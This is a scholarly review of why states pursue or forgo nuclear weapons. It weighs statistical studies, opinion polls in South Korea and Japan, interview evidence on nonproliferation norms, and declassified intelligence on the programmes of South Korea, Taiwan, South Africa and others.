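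In *When Leaders Matter* (2013), Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied leaders as well as countries. They argued that former rebels are more willing to seek nuclear weapons because they value national independence highly, distrust foreign protectors and accept more risk. Their sample covers 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000, and their main model uses 6,949 observations, each for one leader in one year. Forty-one leaders in 16 countries pursued nuclear weapons, in about 3 per cent of the observations.

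In the main model, a rebel past has a coefficient of 2.089, which multiplies the odds of pursuing the bomb by about eight. A leader without a rebel past has about a 4 per cent chance of pursuing it in a given year (odds of 1 to 24), while a leader with one has about a 25 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 3). Both percentages are higher than the historical average because they describe a leader who has not yet spent any time in office without pursuing the bomb. The ratio between them is therefore more informative than either figure.

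In the same model, a defence pact with a superpower cuts the odds of pursuit by nearly four-fifths. But when Fuhrmann and Horowitz looked separately at leaders who had been rebels, alliances did not appear to deter them. Park Chung-hee fits that result. He had taken power in a coup, and he began nuclear work while South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States.

The link between a leader's rebel past and pursuit of the bomb is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The finding rests on fewer separate cases than the sample size suggests. Of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb, 29 had a rebel past, and 14 of those 29 governed France or Yugoslavia, where much of a political generation had resisted wartime occupation. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a leader's past from that of the country's history. To address this, Fuhrmann and Horowitz compared leaders of the same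 country. The association survived, but the comparison could include only countries that pursued the bomb at some point, which excluded 91 per cent of the observations. When they counted each leader only once, a rebel past multiplied the odds of pursuit by about four instead of eight.

### Sanctions that never had to be imposed

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this record is misleading because of a selection effect, in which the governments most afraid of sanctions never start a programme and so never appear in the record.

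In a hypothetical example, 40 governments want nuclear weapons enough to start a programme if nobody would punish them. Thirty depend heavily on American trade or protection, and ten do not. The United States then credibly threatens to punish any programme.

| | Dependent states | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Start a programme despite the threat | 2 | 10 | 12 |
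| Stop after the United States imposes sanctions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The threat of US sanctions discouraged 28 of the 40 states that would otherwise have had nuclear programmes. Washington imposed sanctions on the other 12 and succeeded in two cases, so the policy worked in 75 per cent of cases overall. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 17 per cent, because it would miss the 28 governments that the threat discouraged without leaving any visible sign.

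Miller (2014), in his doctoral thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, describes Taiwan and Pakistan as dependent states that started nuclear weapons programmes because they underestimated the risk of punishment. He concludes that sanctions can stop an existing programme under these conditions.

The visible record would look the same whether the threat deterred the 28 quiet governments or they had never wanted a bomb. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare states that depend on the United States with states that don't, before and after the threat became credible. Miller dates that change to the late 1970s, so his sample, from 1950 to 2000, covers both periods. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. It adds that the likelihood of abstaining correlates highly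 with dependence on the United States.

In the same years, the NPT also came into force and suppliers began to coordinate their export controls. Miller finds that only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued the bomb since the late 1970s, as Solingen would predict from domestic politics. Both would agree that dependent governments care about foreign penalties, so statistics alone cannot show how much of the restraint resulted from US policy. There were so few new programmes after 1980 that coding one or two cases differently could also change the result.

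Evidence from inside governments can help here. In 2026, South Korea's president said that his country could not survive the sanctions that building a bomb would bring. This is the kind of deterrence Miller describes, although a public speech is weaker evidence than private cabinet minutes.

The threat also has to stay credible. Bell et al. (2023) attribute American success to the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear power, and to a domestic consensus that made its promises and threats believable over a long period. Miller (2019) proposes steps to keep sanctions usable against proliferation.

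### Why the treaty's effect is hard to measure

NPT members rarely seek nuclear weapons. The treaty may restrain them, or the governments willing to join may have been those with no interest in the bomb.

A second invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and all 80 join the treaty. Of the 20 interested states, ten join under pressure and ten stay out. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so half of the interested states start a programme whether or not they are members. Five of the 90 members (about 6 per cent) and five of the ten non-members (50 per cent) then start one. A naive comparison of these rates would suggest that the treaty cut the risk by a factor of nine, even though it had no effect.

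The real record contains several kinds of member. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from a Washington research institute, describes three:

- Some governments had no interest in the bomb and joined because it cost them little.
- Some planned to seek it but joined under pressure, and then found that inspections and the threat of punishment stood in the way.
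- Some inherited membership from a previous government and could not leave without revealing their intentions.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after its government had already refused to pay for weapons work. South Korea joined under pressure and kept working on a bomb after it had ratified. Members have reason to present themselves as uninterested in nuclear weapons, so researchers cannot tell from their statements which had already decided against them and which joined under pressure.

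Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 article. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. According to CSIS, they found that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. The method depends on how well the measured variables capture how much a government wanted the bomb, which governments hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but the real effect could still be much smaller than the sixfold difference suggests.

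Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is the strongest statistical evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation, but other studies are less clear. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed or insignificant results.

Comparing members with non-members also misses part of what the treaty might do. If Germany's membership reassured Switzerland, the treaty was restraining Switzerland even before the Swiss ratified it. Compliance among members may also depend on what others do. In a 2022 study of the years 1968 to 2010, Kaplow found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when others had recently committed more violations. This suggests that some governments comply only as long as they think others do, which requires that they can learn of violations.

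It is similarly unclear whether civilian nuclear assistance leads states to seek weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate that going from two civilian cooperation agreements to six raises the probability that a state will pursue them by 124 per cent. A 2014 study by Kaplow and Robert Brown also found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Governments that already want a bomb may seek more help, which would produce the same pattern. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a power programme also creates political obstacles to a bomb, because it makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

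### Uncertain dates and rare events

Montgomery and Sagan (2009) argue in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that the start and end dates of weapons programmes are ambiguous, yet researchers seldom check whether their results hold with different dates. They say the models also omit prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure, and use poor proxies for factors such as the strength of the non-proliferation regime. They add that researchers often choose data sets for convenience, and that some of the findings were already well known.

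The date when a state acquires the bomb depends on the definition used. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, explains that analysts traditionally used the first nuclear test, but have increasingly used the moment when a state has enough fissile material for a weapon. South Africa never tested a weapon, so the older rule would exclude it.

These choices matter because the events are rare. Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one changes a tenth of the cases. Researchers have thousands of observations, but most are of countries that had no interest in the bomb one year and still had none the next. Rarity also makes a model look more accurate than it is. Predicting every year that no leader would pursue the bomb would be right about 97 per cent of the time in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, but it would identify none of the leaders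 who did.

### Poor predictions and changing causes

A model can fit past cases well just because it has enough variables, so a better test is to build it from some of the cases and see whether it predicts the rest. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) used this test to compare theories in *Predicting Proliferation*. They argued that earlier studies had concentrated on explaining programmes and neglected prediction.

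Mark Bell's 2016 review of the field applied three methods to 31 variables from earlier studies, which Solingen and Malnight summarise in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023). Bell ran a very large number of models with different combinations of variables to see which results held up. He tested the models' predictions on cases that had not been used to build them. He also used random forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides the data to find complicated patterns. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the models improved little on a very simple one.

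Bell did not conclude that threats or alliances have no effect, since a variable may work through another one or be measured badly. Solingen and Malnight give trade as an example of poor measurement. Solingen's theory concerns which coalition governs, whereas most statistical studies use the ratio of trade to national output. Park turned South Korea towards exports in 1964, when its trade was still very small, so the ratio would have classified his government wrongly. The criticism is fair, but it also protects Solingen's theory from a test it might fail, and judging coalitions case by case leaves more room for a researcher's expectations to influence the classification.

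Models might also predict poorly because the causes of proliferation have changed. Kaplow tests this in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024). He builds a model from one stretch of years, tests it on other periods, then moves the stretch forward and repeats. If the causes had stayed the same, a model built from early years should work about as well on later ones. He finds that the causes have shifted since 1945, a period in which nuclear technology became easier to obtain and the NPT came into being. This supports Solingen's decision to limit her theory to the years after 1970. But dividing the data to account for the shift leaves researchers with even fewer cases of an already rare event for each period.

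### Where the statistics and the archives disagree

The table compares the archival record with the years of pursuit that Fuhrmann and Horowitz adapted from an earlier version of Bleek's data.

| Country | Years coded as pursuit | Archival record |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1975–90 | Secret programme from 1979; no known presidential order to build a bomb |
| Taiwan | None | Weapons-related programme from 1967; secret work until 1988 |
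| South Korea | 1970–75 | Bomb design project continued until December 1976 |
| South Africa | 1974–78 | Armscor finished its first device in December 1982 |
| Sweden | None | Weapons research, but no decision to build |
| West Germany | None | Joint project with France and Italy, 1957–58 |

The most serious disagreements between data sets are over Brazil and Taiwan, since the archives give better evidence of a weapons programme in Taiwan than in Brazil. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that adding Taiwan and other doubtful cases strengthens their finding about former rebels, because former rebels governed almost all of these states. The same correction could weaken the results of a study of alliances. Taiwan and West Germany both had American guarantees, and a data set that codes them as never having pursued the bomb makes those guarantees look more effective than they were.

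Other data sets classify some states differently. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) records no programme for Australia or Egypt. That is defensible for Australia, but it puts Gorton's campaign for a plutonium-producing reactor in the same category as having no interest in nuclear weapons. A forecasting project at PNNL, an American government laboratory, checked its own model against Singh and Way's categories, which it treated as the "truth".

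A model can also be misleading about a single country, as the case of West Germany shows. Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimate a 28 per cent chance of a West German bomb programme in 1974 under Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, and a 76 per cent chance if a former rebel had governed. West Germany had already signed the NPT by then, and it ratified the treaty in 1975. The German papers from the late 1960s give no reason to expect a programme five years later, whoever was chancellor.

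Statistics can reveal influences that archives miss. Good Authority, a political science site, makes this point about nuclear crises, in which a danger may be so obvious to leaders that nobody writes it down. Similarly, a government that had relied on an American security guarantee for twenty years might never mention it when rejecting a bomb. If protected states seek nuclear weapons less often than similar unprotected ones, the guarantee probably matters even where the records don't mention it.

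The statistical evidence is strongest on broad tendencies. Threatened states seek the bomb more often, and states with a protector or much to lose from sanctions seek it less often, although no single measure of threat, protection or exposure to sanctions has proved reliable. The evidence is weaker on how to stop a programme once it exists. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) examined reversals from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting cooperative commitments worked better than coercion, which could backfire. That agrees with Reardon's reading of the Reagan–Chun bargain in South Korea, but governments that accept a lasting bargain may also be the ones readiest to stop.

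None of these data sets directly measures whether a government expected to be caught. Treaty membership and dependence on the United States are only partial substitutes, because both can also be true of a government that does not want a bomb. Researchers can code only the programmes they know about, so a government that successfully hid one and then abandoned it is counted as never having tried.

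## Norms and opinion surveys: do people and governments think the bomb is wrong?

The statistical models leave out shame and prestige, which are hard to measure. But some scholars think governments choose not to build a bomb largely because other states, and often their own citizens, would consider it improper. The evidence comes from interviews with officials and, more recently, from opinion surveys.

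### The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another. This section is about the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which differs from the norm against using them. Nina Tannenwald called the norm against use the nuclear taboo, and used it to explain why no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A state can follow either norm without the other. Britain and France own nuclear weapons but have never used them in war, while Japan and Germany own none but rely on American threats to use them. A 2013 study by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suggested that the American public may not feel bound by the taboo, but this does little to explain why capable states don't build the bomb.

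*Nonproliferation Norms* (Rublee 2009) gives the fullest account of how the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons works, covering Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Rublee borrows three processes from social psychology. In persuasion, a government stops wanting the weapon. In social conformity, it still wants the weapon but refrains to win approval or avoid disapproval. In identification, it follows the example of another state that matters to it.

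Only a government persuaded that the bomb is wrong would reliably refrain from building it if nobody were watching. One that refrains to protect its reputation would not lose that reputation if its programme stayed secret. One that copies an admired ally would refrain without inspections, but it may change its mind when the ally does.

Rublee argues that in democracies, opponents of the bomb used the international norm against it to make their rivals look disreputable. In Egypt and Libya, she argues, export controls and sanctions delayed the programmes, but the leaders also came to accept that nuclear weapons were inappropriate as well as too expensive. That change in belief is difficult to prove, because a leader who gives up a programme under pressure has good reason to claim a change of mind.

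### What Japanese officials told Rublee

The most detailed interview evidence is on Japan. *The Future of Japanese Nuclear Policy* (Rublee 2009) draws on conversations with officials and defence experts, mostly in 2003 and 2007. After China's first test, the Japanese government ordered a secret study, whose reports in 1968 and 1970 found no technical obstacle to a bomb but advised against it. A bomb would have reduced Japan's dependence on the United States and restored some national pride, but it would also have strained the alliance, taken money from economic growth, made the region more dangerous and probably isolated Japan. Isolation is a social penalty, but the other reasons would have mattered even without a norm against nuclear weapons.

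Japan took until 1976 to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its politicians disagreed about what they would give up by joining. The left agreed once the government promised to keep its policy of not making or possessing nuclear weapons or allowing them into Japan. The right wanted security guarantees and protection for the nuclear power industry. Most officials and politicians in the centre considered refusal unthinkable because it would cause a rift with Washington.

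The norm is more visible in a 1995 review by Japan's Defense Agency, prompted partly by North Korea's nuclear work. A spokesman later said the agency had scrapped a plan for nuclear weapons because it feared violating the treaty, undermining the American military presence and provoking a backlash in Asia. A Japanese nuclear expert told Rublee that the damage to the treaty system was "part of their reasoning to say no". The review is good evidence because the agency conducted it in private. However, the government has not published the text, and the spokesman had reason to present Japan as a loyal member of the treaty.

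Some officials seemed to dislike the weapons themselves. One senior defence official, who had studied in the United States, found it hard to discuss nuclear strategy there without moral judgement and said of the weapons, "I hate them." Others described politicians who might privately favour a bomb but would never say so, because a hawkish reputation could cost them their seats. Those politicians' restraint depends on voters' views and lasts only as long as those views do.

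The treaty also gave campaigners a standard for judging the government. Peace Depot, a small Japanese group, recorded the promises Japan made at the 2000 treaty conference and published reviews of how well the government kept them. Within five years, newspapers had run more than a hundred articles on the group's work.

### Before the treaty, and under the umbrella

An explanation that relies on the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits poorly with the dates. The joint project of West Germany, France and Italy ended in 1958, the Swiss planners lost their funding in 1964, and the Swedish government refused to fund the country's last proposal in 1966. The treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Rublee could reply that disapproval of the bomb was growing before then, and Swedish opponents did draw on the disarmament talks of the 1950s. But this does not explain Switzerland, where voters twice refused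 to restrict the government's options.

The norm may better explain why governments did not reconsider. Several Japanese defence experts told Rublee that the domestic debate never regained its earlier intensity after ratification, because Japan had made a commitment and was unlikely to break it.

American protection also makes it difficult to judge how much the norm mattered in Japan. Solingen argues that the alliance, the ruling party's reliance on economic growth, the public's "nuclear allergy" and institutional obstacles together made Japan's restraint almost inevitable. Because all these causes favored restraint, we cannot tell from Japan's case whether any one of them was decisive. Solingen adds that American protection helped opponents of a Japanese bomb win arguments at home, so the norm may have depended partly on that protection.

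Rublee's own evidence points the same way. According to it, American protection is the most critical external influence on Japanese policy, and losing it would give Japan reason to take the nuclear option much more seriously. Several of the experts thought stronger conventional forces might replace the guarantee, so losing it would not necessarily lead to a bomb. A book reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* offers another rival explanation, crediting American diplomacy with bringing Japan and Egypt, two of Rublee's five cases, into the treaty.

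On this evidence, the Japanese government mostly conformed to the expectations of its ally, the United States, as much as to a global norm against nuclear weapons. The public is more likely to have been persuaded that the weapons are wrong, because it remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki and had no alliance to manage.

### South Korean majorities for a bomb

From 25 to 27 August 2026, Gallup Korea interviewed 1,001 South Korean adults by telephone and found 65 per cent in favour of having nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. According to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), support was 78 per cent among followers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 per cent among followers of President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party. The response rate was 9.5 per cent (김, *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*, 2026), which is a larger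 worry than the margin of error because the people who answered may differ from those who did not.

Fear of an invasion cannot explain all of this support. Only 39 per cent thought the North might start a war, so at least a quarter of the sample wanted the bomb but did not think so. Seventy per cent thought their own forces were stronger than the North's. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) describes how Donald Trump ordered a smaller American role in the annual joint exercise a week before the poll. That may have worried some respondents, but support was already high before his order.

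In February 2026, the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* had found 80 per cent in favour, the highest figure since the Seoul institute began asking in 2010. The lowest was 54.8 per cent, in 2018. The 15-point gap between two polls six months apart could reflect a change of opinion, but the two organisations also worded their questions differently. Answers about war vary even more. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) found that roughly 72 per cent of South Koreans believed a conflict was imminent, almost twice the share that told Gallup the North might start one. Single figures on these subjects deserve little trust, but the long run of majorities is solid.

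### Support when the bomb has a price

Asan also asked its respondents whether they would still want nuclear weapons if particular consequences followed.

| Consequence mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 14.3% |
| International sanctions | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| Possible withdrawal of American troops | 52.2% | 34.9% |
| Nuclear facilities and tests in South Korea | 54.1% | 34.9% |

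Support survived each consequence, but the prospect of losing the American troops cut it by about a third. The questions probably understate how much the consequences would reduce support, because they describe what "could" follow, one consequence at a time, to people who have just said they want the bomb and may wish to seem consistent. A government that built one might face all the consequences together. The Asan Institute's researchers made this point about their 2025 survey in *Asan Issue Brief Release* (2025), and found that people reacted most to specific consequences close to home. In 2026, support for bringing back American nuclear weapons fell from 60.4 to 35.4 per cent when the question placed them in the respondent's own city or province.

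Experiments avoid the problem of consistency by giving different groups different information and comparing their answers. In a South Korean experiment in December 2020, 73.4 per cent supported a bomb when told that it would bring no economic or human losses. Describing the economic damage from sanctions lowered support by 25.1 points, and describing deaths from a preventive strike lowered it by 19.4 points. Describing both lowered it by 29.6 points, to about 44 per cent. Reading about foreign punishment may have made some people more determined, which would have offset part of the effect.

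The duration of the sanctions matters too. Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports a Seoul National University survey in which 37 per cent of respondents said they would accept "permanent" economic sanctions in exchange for a bomb.

### Support among people who trust the guarantee

If an ally's protection can substitute for a bomb, people who trust the ally should want a bomb less. There is some evidence for this from South Korea. In April 2023 the United States and South Korea issued the Washington Declaration, which promised closer consultation on nuclear planning. In polls cited in the Korea Daily article, support for a bomb fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent after the declaration, then rose to 71.4 per cent the following year.

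In other surveys, greater trust in the American guarantee did not go with lower support for a South Korean bomb. Asan found that the share of South Koreans who expected the United States to use nuclear weapons in their defence rose from 48.9 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2026, while support for a bomb also rose. Kim and Jeong's *Preventive Nuclearization* (2025) analysed a 2023 poll in which about 90 per cent expected some American military response to a North Korean nuclear attack, and found that people who trusted the guarantee were no less likely to support a bomb. Support was higher among people who worried about a shift in world power and were pessimistic about relations with the North. Kim and Jeong infer that South Koreans trust the alliance today but want a weapon before it weakens, much as a declining state may prefer to fight now rather than later.

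That inference is reasonable, but one survey cannot establish which belief came first. The survey also does not contradict the statistical finding that guarantees make allied governments less likely to seek nuclear weapons, because a government can decide that a guarantee is enough even if its voters want both a guarantee and their own weapons.

### What officials and experts think

South Korea's foreign policy elite is much more cautious about building a bomb than its public. Early in 2024, the Washington research institute CSIS polled academics, officials and other specialists. According to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*, opponents mainly cited sanctions and damage to the country's reputation, and 51 per cent of them would change their minds if American troops left. In Rublee's terms, these opponents were conforming, and much of their opposition depended on the alliance.

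CSIS's next survey also covered Japan and finished in October 2025. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (The Star, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the South Korean specialists and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese ones opposed a bomb for their own country or were unsure. These figures may overstate the resistance because they count unsure respondents together with opponents. South Korean supporters mainly wanted a bomb to deal with North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried more about whether the United States would stay committed.

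The survey also suggested that if either country acquired nuclear weapons, support for them in the other could rise quickly, possibly by more than if the United States reduced its troops. If so, each country's restraint depends partly on confidence that the other is not building them, just as Switzerland's depended partly on confidence that West Germany was not. But people are poor at predicting how they would react to a shock. Experts told Rublee they were surprised by how calm the Japanese public stayed after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

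### Japan and Europe

Most Japanese still oppose a bomb. After a senior official said in December 2025 that Japan should possess nuclear weapons, 62.6 per cent disagreed, 16.7 per cent agreed and the rest were unsure, according to Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Even among supporters of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet, only 21.8 per cent agreed. In an experiment described in USALI's *Talking Points*, nearly 70 per cent of Japanese respondents remained opposed to acquiring the bomb after reading arguments about the alliance, foreign threats and morality.

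Japan's steady opposition to having the bomb fits the idea that people were persuaded it is wrong better than anything in the South Korean polls does. But interest in sharing American weapons, as NATO allies do, is also growing in Japan, so many Japanese may object more to owning a bomb than to being defended by one. Perry World House's *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* notes that anti-nuclear feeling remains strong there while support for stronger deterrence grows.

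German opinion is less settled, since the polls that Marina Henke and Payne cite range from an even split to a two-to-one majority against a German bomb. Public opinion can also change greatly within a decade, as it did in Sweden, where it turned decisively against the bomb between 1957 and 1965.

### From opinion to policy

South Korean majorities have favoured a bomb in every Asan survey since 2010, under presidents from both main parties, but no government has started a programme. Respondents face no consequences for supporting a bomb, whereas a president who pursued one would have to deal with sanctions and the American reaction. The polls do not show how many voters would choose a candidate on this issue, or would still support a bomb if the economy suffered.

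Public opposition to nuclear weapons has a clearer effect when politicians expect voters to punish them for seeking them. A former ambassador and a defence expert told Rublee that this was the case in Japan. Majority support, as in South Korea, removes that obstacle but does not force the government to build them.

Most of these polls also do not ask whether the bomb is wrong. Someone who opposes it may be worried about trade, and someone who supports it may see it as a regrettable necessity. The questions concern a weapon the world would know about, so the answers cannot show how many opponents would accept a secret one.

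## Intelligence records: did the celebrated cases depend on detection?

Opinion polls measure attitudes to a bomb that the whole world would know about. Declassified intelligence files are useful for studying secret programmes, because they record when outsiders learned of each one. Discovery cannot be the reason a government stopped if it did so before anyone found out, although fear of discovery might have been. If the government stopped afterwards, discovery may have been the reason or may have made no difference.

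### South Korea and Taiwan: discovery came first

Park Chung-hee's government had been working towards nuclear weapons for almost four years before American officials began to suspect it. In July 1974 the outgoing ambassador, Philip Habib, reported that the embassy in Seoul had a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. His sources included South Korean diplomats and a newspaper editorial. An official in the foreign ministry's treaties office had disclosed that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT.

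Suppliers provided firmer evidence, as Burr (2017) recounts in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Canada's ambassador told his American counterpart that the South Koreans were anxious to buy a research reactor, and that Canada was reluctant because they might divert its plutonium. A French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, told the head of the American arms control agency that France was negotiating the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Park himself had let journalists know that his scientists were under orders to produce a bomb by 1977, according to a report prepared for Henry Kissinger in November 1974.

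In January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. By 3 March a National Security Council memorandum (1975) had placed the programme in its initial stages. Park gave up the French plant in January 1976, about eighteen months after Habib's report. The American pressure that persuaded him could not have begun without the discovery of the programme. His bomb designers might have failed anyway, but the French plant would have given them plutonium.

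The United States suspected early on that Taiwan wanted a bomb. Its embassy reported Chiang Kai-shek's interest in one in 1966, a year before the programme formally began. In November 1972 American analysts estimated that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons, because it could lose American support by doing so. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents what outsiders found after that.

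| Year | What outsiders found | Who found it | Taiwan's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Contacts with Belgian and French firms about a reprocessing plant | American officials | Said it had dropped the idea |
| 1976 | Further talks about a plant; suspicious work at the nuclear institute | American embassies; the IAEA's head of safeguards | Promised no reprocessing |
| 1977 | An exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover | Probably an IAEA inspector | Accepted American demands to redirect its research |
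| 1978 | Signs of secret enrichment work | A visiting American team | Denied any intention to build weapons |
| 1988 | A hot cell for separating plutonium | American officials, after an informant left | Dismantled it and shut the reactor |

An American team that visited in May 1979 found nothing to worry about. The hot cell came to light because of Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director. According to NDTV's *Chang Hsein-Yi almost made Taiwan a nuclear power*, the CIA first telephoned him in 1969 or 1970 and invited him to lunch, but he was not interested. He agreed to talk during a trip to the United States in 1980, took a lie-detector test and became an informant in 1984. The CIA brought him out with his wife and three children in January 1988. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that he later told a video conference he had feared ambitious politicians of any party.

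American officials visited the institute soon after Chang left and found the hot cell, which had not yet separated any plutonium. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), a news digest, reported in March that Taiwan had stopped building the secret plant. Years of inspections had not prevented this work, and Taiwan stopped only when an insider exposed it.

### South Africa: a test site seen from space

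On 6 August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, informed President Carter that a Soviet satellite had detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Four days later, in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, Christopher (1977) sent the White House a draft reply that said Washington had "no evidence" of a South African weapon or test preparations and asked for the site's coordinates. By 14 August the State Department (1977) had told France that American technical intelligence had confirmed the site. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* suggests that the Americans already had similar images and had not told London. American analysts later dated the site's construction to mid-1976, about a year before Brezhnev's message.

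Exposure stopped the test, but the programme continued. That same month, American analysts correctly judged, partly from what they knew of the country's leaders, that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that the analysts did not know how far the work had got during the 1980s. When F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons, he was not responding to anyone's discovery of them.

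In the early 1990s, even after South Africa had opened its plants to inspection, the CIA director's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about whether it had declared all its enriched uranium or moved some abroad. Richelson reports that no evidence of deception has emerged since the end of white minority rule.

### Surprises and open secrets

Argentina's government secretly enriched its first uranium in early 1981. In September 1982 American analysts reported "great uncertainty" about its nuclear intentions, although they found no military component in the programme, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falklands Defeat* (1982). On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of the atomic energy commission, announced that a pilot enrichment plant was working. Brazil had received advance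 notice, but the CIA had not. A fortnight later CIA analysts admitted in *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) that they did "not know how" Argentina had obtained the technology.

Castro Madero's announcement apparently surprised the incoming elected government too. CIA analysts thought he had timed it to convince the new president, Raúl Alfonsín, that nuclear research deserved funding. Alfonsín had campaigned against weapons research, so Argentina's restraint cannot have resulted from foreign discovery of the plant. In the CIA (1985) assessment, analysts still had not changed their view of Argentina's interest in weapons, although they thought its new facilities could support a weapons effort.

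Journalists had more to do with Brazil's case than American intelligence did. A newspaper revealed the shafts at the Cachimbo air base in 1986, seven years into the secret programme and four years before President Collor had them closed.

Outsiders could learn of Sweden's programme without spies, because the country's commander-in-chief had publicly argued for the bomb in 1954. In April 1957 the CIA judged that Swedish reactors would allow some weapons within five years, an estimate it soon cut to four, according to *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024). That May the State Department's intelligence analysts thought a Swedish bomb likely within ten years. By the 1960s they described a stalemate in which the government would delay as long as it could, as Burr shows in *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports*. The prime minister, Tage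 Erlander, had already privately decided against the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Will China Help Pakistan Get the Bomb* (2016).

Switzerland combined public statements with secret studies. The Swiss National Museum reports that in February 1946 a minister confidentially ordered the country's new atomic energy commission to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb". In 1958 the government openly claimed the right to nuclear weapons. The Americans heard of the 1963 production study before it was finished, and a year before the programme lost its funding.

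### Sorting the decisions by route

The table groups these decisions by the three routes to restraint from the theory section. South Africa and South Korea appear twice because each made different decisions for different reasons.

| Route | Decision | How outsiders learned of the work | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not want the bomb enough | Sweden refuses funds, 1966 | Commander-in-chief's campaign, 1954 | Public knowledge |
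| | Switzerland refuses funds, 1964 | Government declaration, 1958 | Public knowledge |
| | Argentina builds an enrichment plant but no bomb | Its own announcement, 1983 | Restraint |
| | South Africa dismantles its weapons, 1990–91 | Its own disclosure, 1993 | Decision |
| Gave up the option in a bargain | South Korea cuts back weapons research under Chun Doo-hwan, 1980–82 | Diplomats and suppliers, from 1974 | Discovery |
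| | Brazil accepts inspections, 1990–91 | Newspapers, 1986; its own announcement of enrichment, 1987 | Discovery |
| Stopped after others found out | South Korea gives up the French plant, 1976 | Diplomats and suppliers, from 1974 | Discovery |
| | Taiwan closes facilities, 1977–78 and 1988 | Embassies, inspectors, an informant | Discovery |
| | South Africa cancels its test, 1977 | Soviet satellite | Discovery |

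Discovery before a decision does not prove that it caused the decision, though discovery afterward rules it out as a cause. Sweden's interest, for example, had been public for twelve years when the government refused the last request for money. Brazil's place in the table is the least certain because, although Collor and Carlos Menem exchanged inspection rights, nobody can show that Brazil's government as a whole had wanted a bomb.

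### How good were the forecasts?

Those cases are few and famous. For a broader test of intelligence, Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, collected American forecasts, made from 1957 to 1966, of other countries' nuclear intentions. He counted a forecast as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or worse than even odds and it did not. Of the 199 forecasts clear enough to test, nearly 80 per cent were correct.

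Forecast accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. The early analysts mostly overestimated proliferation. According to the study's online appendix, 32 of their 43 forecasts in 1957–58 predicted proliferation, and fewer than half of those came true. Seven countries account for much of the later improvement: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Analysts had wrongly concluded at least twice that each of them planned to build a bomb.

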